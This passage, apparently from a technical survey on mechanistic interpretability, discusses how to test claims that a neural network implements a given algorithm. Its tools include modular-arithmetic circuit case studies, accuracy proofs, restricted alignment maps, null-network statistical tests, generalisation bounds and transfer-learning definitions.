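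The ρ-sets also explain why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to multiplication modulo n, where some numbers have no inverse. The transformer it studies appears to use different circles for different parts of the input range.

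### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by what each can prove about a network. The most direct proof that a network is accurate is to run it on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. A good explanation should permit a shorter proof, because it covers many inputs at once. Their method, adapted from earlier work on another task, has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
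2. Find a lower limit on the right answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

For example, if the idealised network's lead is at least 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. Under the ρ-set explanation, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the second step needs only one run.

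For 100 networks, the ρ-set proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, while the coset proofs guaranteed 0%. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Their guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks departed from the ρ-set explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

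A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof checks the real weights. A contrived alignment map like the one for the four-input network would also offer little advantage. A proof would have to check the map's assignments one at a time, so it would be no shorter than a proof that runs every input. A more complex map therefore makes this kind of proof longer, whereas IIA doesn't account for the map's complexity.

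Interventions were less decisive here. Stander and colleagues had used a series of them to support the coset account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the account can't fit, the results still favored it. A failed proof, however, is only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset proof had to use worst-case assumptions about everything the account leaves open, such as the exact output weights, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of these may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A successful proof also guarantees only facts about the network's outputs, so it can't replace a test of what happens when one of the claimed variables changes.

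### Counting under four standards

The number of algorithms depends on which differences we ignore. The table's linear-map column shows whether an invertible linear map, optionally plus a constant, converts the variables of one description into those of the other. A full causal match requires every variable and step in one description to have a counterpart in the other that responds to interventions in the same way.

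| Compared | Same answers | Shared inner variable | Linear map | Full causal match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and Pizza | One | One, if the variable is the angle of a + b | Two | Two |
| Disc and torus | One | One, if the variable is the angle of a + b | Two | Two |
| Same method, different frequencies | One | One, if the variable is a + b itself | Two | Two |
| Standard representation and its cosets | One | Two | One | Two |

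The first column would distinguish the Clock from the Pizza if it required the same scores, not just the same answers. In the second column they count as the same algorithm if the value map ignores the Pizza's varying length, because both methods eventually produce the angle of a + b. They count as different again if the midpoint is included as a variable. Modulo 12, the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both add up to 8, so they give the same point in the Clock, but their midpoints are at different distances from the centre. No invertible map, linear or otherwise, can send that single point to both midpoints.

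That argument applies to the idealised algorithms, but a real network's hidden state usually keeps some separate information about a and b. If the maps are unrestricted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues would let a researcher match either algorithm to that state. The dispute over whether a network is a Clock or a Pizza therefore makes sense only if both sides restrict the maps.

The last row differs because it compares two descriptions of the same networks. The matrix entries and the coset tests are different variables, but each set is a linear function of the other. The descriptions still differ in the steps between the inputs and those variables. In one, the network multiplies matrices, and in the other it tests places for equality. Wu and colleagues found that neither description specifies how the neurons combine to carry out these steps.

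Networks most often differ in which frequencies they use. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and found that all the networks fitted the general algorithm, but the representations they used varied with the random initialization. They call the first finding weak universality and count the second as evidence against strong universality, the idea that similar training always produces the same circuits. For a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. If a claim allows this relabelling, networks with different frequencies count as the same, but we can't use it to predict which sums a network will get wrong if we remove one of its frequencies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the question of which representations training selects as an open problem.

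## When does "computes X up to a transformation" stop being testable?

An implementation claim is testable if some network could give all the right outputs and still not satisfy the claim. We can check this by fixing the algorithm and the class of admissible transformations, then asking which networks solve the task but don't count as implementing the algorithm. If there are none, the claim is vacuous, and evidence for it shows only that the network solves the task. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove them wrong.

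### Counting the networks a claim excludes

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, each either 0 or 1, so the layer has four possible states. For hierarchical equality, every input falls into one of four cases: both pairs are alike, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Suppose also that each case gets its own state, and the rest of the network maps each state to the right answer. The states can be assigned to the cases in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, each giving a different network that is correct on every input.

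In eight of them, one neuron holds L and the other holds R. In another eight, one neuron holds L and the other holds the final answer, as in Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit. In the last eight, one neuron holds R and the other holds the final answer. One possible claim is that, after an admissible map, the first coordinate is L and the second is R, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Admissible class | Networks that pass | Networks that fail |
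|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 1 | 23 |
| Reordering neurons and swapping 0 with 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Any invertible linear map, plus a constant | 8 | 16 |
| Any one-to-one map of the four states | 24 | 0 |

Allowing linear maps admits no more networks than allowing reordering and swapping. Linear maps keep opposite corners of a square opposite, and only the first eight networks have "both alike" and "neither alike" at opposite corners. If any one-to-one map is allowed, the claim means only that the layer keeps the four cases apart. A layer that held only the final answer would not satisfy the claim, but a probe could show that too.

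What a claim excludes also depends on which experiments count as tests of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher only switches off parts of the network and checks whether the rest still gives the right outputs, the results fit an explanation that uses only A, one that uses only B, and one that uses both. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Likewise, forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A.

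Preferring simple explanations would not have helped, because A and B are interchangeable and the correct explanation is the longest. Méloux and colleagues prove that, if some explanation gets every test exactly right, adding new kinds of tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But more interventions on L and R can't make the claim in the last row of the table testable, because once a one-to-one map has put L and R into the two coordinates, all 24 networks respond identically to changes in L and R.

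### Choosing the class after seeing the result

A researcher may start with a narrow class of transformations and widen it until the claim succeeds. Someone who tries reordering, then linear maps, then every one-to-one map will eventually pass all 24 networks. The claim "this network implements both equalities, up to whatever class turned out to be needed" therefore excludes nothing, just as if the researcher had allowed every map from the start. If the search stops at linear maps, the narrower claim is still informative about that network, but the researcher can't present the success as a test the network might have failed.

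Repeating a search also raises the chance of a false positive. If each search has a 5% chance of passing a network that lacks the mechanism, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers made this mistake on purpose. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the usual analysis, they tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

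The choice of success threshold allows the same freedom. In the first experiments with learned rotations, the best match between "both equalities" and groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.73. This would count as implementing the algorithm without any rotation if the threshold were 0.7, but not if it were 0.9. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for clear criteria of success and failure. For an implementation claim, that means fixing the class of maps, the layer, the number of coordinates per variable and the required IIA before the search.

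Requiring researchers to fix the class of transformations in advance could prevent discoveries like the onion code, which was found in recurrent networks only after linear searches had failed. Sutter and colleagues, in their work on parasite features, recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail. That is sensible for exploration, which Méloux and colleagues exempt from their statistical rules. A claim found this way then needs a new test with the class and threshold fixed beforehand, ideally on networks not used in the search, such as copies trained from other random starts.

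Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token in nine copies of each of four sizes of Pythia. In all four sizes, heads that do this strongly appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The positions of these heads varied much more than the timing. A test on new copies could therefore reasonably require such a head to exist but not to be in a particular layer.

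Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who fixes the class of transformations in advance can still pick one that favours a preferred algorithm. They ask only that the choice be public, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### Limiting what the map can compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives one reason for drawing the line in a particular place. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers a variant of Putnam's argument in which a waterfall "plays chess" because someone has labelled its initial states with positions and its final states with good moves.

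Aaronson argues that using the waterfall to play chess would require an efficient way to turn a position into an initial state of the waterfall and to read a move off its final state. That procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that does not and that needs similar time and memory.

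Complexity theorists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems among those solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem counts as hardest if a program with access to a solver for it could solve all the others. Theorists restrict that program, for example to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because a program allowed polynomial time could solve the other problems without the solver, and every problem would count as hardest. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence has content only if the translation uses a model of computation too weak to solve the problems themselves.

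This rules out the map built for the four-input network, which supplied the algorithm's answer for 12 of its 16 labels. It also rules out finding L in a layer that only copies the inputs by using a map that can itself test whether w equals x. A linear map can't perform that test alone, but the value map must also be limited, because when the inputs are 0s and 1s, a linear map can compute w − x, and a value map that treats 0 as yes and both 1 and −1 as no would complete the test.

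Counting steps is a poor way to apply the limit to short algorithms. "Both equalities" consists of only three comparisons. Rotating 16 neurons takes 256 multiplications, while the recoding of Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit takes one comparison, so a limit on steps would reject the rotation before the recoding. Aaronson's criterion avoids this problem because it concerns what a class of maps can compute, regardless of the size of any particular map. But whether a class is weak enough depends on the task. A weighted sum followed by a threshold can't solve hierarchical equality, but it can solve the AND task. The claim that a layer has already computed p AND q is therefore empty if the transformation may itself be a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

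Description length, the number of bits needed to write the map down, has the opposite problem. The map for "both equalities" has a short description: run the algorithm on the label, then pick an unused hidden state that gives the resulting answer. To exclude it, a limit would have to be shorter than the algorithm, which is only three comparisons, and a limit that short would exclude almost every other map too. A looser limit would reject the map only if it had to be written as a table. With ten possible items there are 10,000 inputs, and the map has to cover every combination of a base, a source for L and a source for R, which makes 10¹² labels. At one bit per label, that table takes 10¹² bits, while a table that solves the whole task takes only 10,000.

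Complexity theory also describes how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size, and any task of fixed size can be solved with a table of fixed size. Aaronson accepts that perfect chess on an ordinary board takes a constant number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, but replies that growth rates have proved informative in practice. In hierarchical equality, if the number of possible items grows from 10 to 100, a table of answers grows from 10,000 rows to 100 million, but the algorithm still makes three comparisons. A map that needs a new entry for each new input is therefore doing something that the algorithm does not.

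### Comparison with null networks

Instead of setting a limit on the map, a researcher can apply the same search to networks in which the claimed mechanism should be absent. If they score as well as the network under study, the score is no evidence for the claim. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. Let B be the number of null networks and let T be the score, such as IIA. Then

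p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1).

With 99 null networks, the p-value is (k + 1)/(99 + 1), where k is the number of null networks that score at least as high as the studied network. It is 0.01 if none do, 0.05 if four do, and 1 if all 99 do. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the studied network as one more draw, so a network that came from the null family has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. If unrestricted maps reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on random networks, as nonlinear maps did on untrained Pythia models, a perfect score on the trained network gives p = 1.

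The test can also account for repeated searches. A researcher who tries 20 classes could divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, but reaching the resulting threshold of 0.0025 takes at least 399 null networks. Running all 20 searches on every null network and comparing the best scores is easier, and 99 null networks are enough.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, comparing BERT with 100 copies that had random weights. At every layer of the trained model, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than chance but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. The layers that failed the test may still hold the information, since much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

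The choice of null networks determines what a low p-value means. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the trained word vectors in the null networks and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the later layers had added something beyond the word vectors.

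A null can't test a claim if the claim's admissible class contains the change that turns the studied network into that null. For example, Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of the hidden state among their options for a null. An unpenalised linear probe scores the same after a rotation, so this null gives p = 1 for every claim based on such a probe, including the true ones.

Networks with random weights are also easy to beat, because they usually can't do the task. Beating 99 of them shows that training produced some relevant structure, but not necessarily the claimed algorithm. Even a parasite feature could pass this test, since it links directions that exist in the trained model. Networks that solve the task by a rival method are a better comparison, because they are exactly the networks the claim is supposed to exclude. In the small example, these are the 16 networks that store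 the final answer alongside L or R. For a large model, nobody has a set of such networks.

### New inputs and unfamiliar ones

Alignment maps can overfit, so researchers test them on interventions that they did not use to find the map. Aaronson discusses a theorem by Leslie Valiant that indicates how many tests are needed. Suppose a researcher considers H different maps and finds one that gives the algorithm's answer on every one of m random interventions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the map is wrong on at most a share ε of further interventions from the same source, provided that

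m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(H/δ).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if the researcher fixed a single map beforehand, H = 1 and 93 successes are enough. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles, which at 32 bits each gives 2³⁸⁴⁰ possible rotations. A map found by searching through these rotations needs about 53,000 successes on the interventions used in the search. If the researcher then tests that map on fresh interventions, 93 successes are again enough, because the map was fixed before those tests.

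The guarantee covers only interventions from the same source as those tested. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training sentences mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for these sentences might represent "doctor" or "male", and we cannot determine which by testing on similar sentences. The difference matters because only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. In Pythia, too, a map that had passed with familiar names failed a test with entirely new ones.

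No finite set of tests removes this problem. Any network that solves hierarchical equality with ten items can be given an extra neuron that stays at zero for those ten but reverses the answer whenever an eleventh appears. On the original items, the two networks respond identically to every input and to every intervention that leaves the new neuron alone. Restricting the allowed maps doesn't help, because the hidden states the researcher sees differ only by an extra zero. Tests on new inputs can refute a claim about those inputs, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the claim holds for inputs not yet tested.

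An algorithm found inside a network can still be a good guide to unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Their main method has three steps:

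1. Use DAS on ordinary questions to find the coordinates that hold a variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar question and copy those coordinates into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the unfamiliar question is right.

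Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. When they changed the currency sign in the price task, for example from dollars to lira, their method reached 0.86. Neither the model's own confidence nor a probe trained on the last token of the question exceeded 0.63. Across five tasks, each changed in two ways, their method scored highest in eight of the ten cases.

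This supports the view of Geiger, Harding and Icard that an algorithm helps with prediction if the network encodes it in a form native to its own workings. But Huang and colleagues used only rotations, so their results don't show that more flexible maps would predict worse. Predictions improved as IIA rose, but this relation no longer held when IIA was close to 1. Some coordinates in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive success to choose between representations with similar IIA.

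### What a network learns next

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes defining a network's algorithm without using maps, by how quickly the network learns other tasks. In his example, a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might be doubling the input and then adding two, adding one and then doubling, or recalling four memorised answers.

To find out how a network computes 2x + 2, Morrison trains it further on new tasks. A network that computes it as 2x + 2 can reach 4x + 2 by changing one number, but needs two changes to reach 4x + 4. A network that computes it as 2(x + 1) can reach 4x + 4, or 4(x + 1), with one change, but needs two to reach 4x + 2, or 4(x + ½). A network that memorised its four answers has to change all of them for either task, so it should learn both equally fast.

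Morrison tried this on two small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The first was faster at learning 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, and the second at learning 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. He concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second does not implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

*Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) later applied the method to networks that classify pictures of ellipses. Some networks seemed to detect area and circularity separately, and others jointly. Decoding and representational similarity analysis had not revealed this difference. The method may therefore be more sensitive than these analyses, or it may respond to something other than the algorithm. Testing it on networks built to follow a known algorithm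 would help decide between these explanations.

Morrison acknowledges that, on his definition, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data. This is awkward because exact symmetries can change how a network learns. For example, a network that computes u(vx + d) gives 2x + 2 both when u = 0.2 and v = d = 10 and when u = 20 and v = d = 0.1. Each version first computes a multiple of x + 1 and then rescales it, and rescaling one neuron turns either version into the other.

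Under gradient descent, the first version learns mainly by changing u, which raises the slope and the constant together, so it learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2. The second learns mainly by changing v and d, which can change separately, and on the inputs 1 to 4 it learns 4x + 2 faster. Morrison's definition would therefore assign the two versions different algorithms, although every step of their computation matches. This violates the minimum requirement that an implementation claim should still hold after an exact symmetry is applied to the network. The definition is better suited to predicting what a network will learn than to describing what the network computes now.

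### One circuit under all four safeguards

The safeguards can give conflicting results for a single claim. One example is the claim that Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit implements "both equalities" once its final answer, D₂, is recoded as whether it matches D₁ (whether w and x are alike). In this example, D₂ again comes from a table of all 10,000 combinations of ten items, and the null networks are 99 random picks from the 24 networks in the small example.

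| Safeguard | Version of the test | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The map may not check whether two values agree | Fails |
| Cost | The map may make at most half of the algorithm's comparisons | Passes, with one of three |
| Null networks | One recoding, fixed in advance | p is about 0.05 |
| Null networks | The best one-to-one recoding for each network | p = 1 |
| Generalisation | New interventions with the same ten items | Passes |
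| Generalisation | An eleventh item | Fails, because the table has no entry for it |
| Further learning | Retraining to answer yes only if both pairs are alike | Fails, because 8,100 table entries must change |

The p-value is about 0.05 because a fixed recoding works for only one of the 24 networks, so it should succeed on about four of the 99. In the last row, a network with separate L and R would have to change its answer only when neither pair is alike.

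The results of the cost and null-network tests depend on the map, while the results of the eleventh-item and retraining tests depend on how the circuit computes D₂. If D₂ came from a part that compares y with z, the circuit could pass the last two tests, but the strict cost limit would still reject the recoding. That rejection would be correct for the map but misleading about the circuit, because a researcher could find R directly in that part without recoding anything.

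Conversely, a network can pass the strict limit on recoding and still fail on new items. Suppose it has one neuron for L and one for R, but sets each by looking up the pair of items in a table of the 100 possible pairs. It needs no recoding, but it fails on an eleventh item because the table has no entry for it. This failure refutes the claim that the network can compare any two items, but not the claim that it implements "both equalities" for the original ten, because that algorithm specifies which variables the network computes and leaves open how it compares two items.
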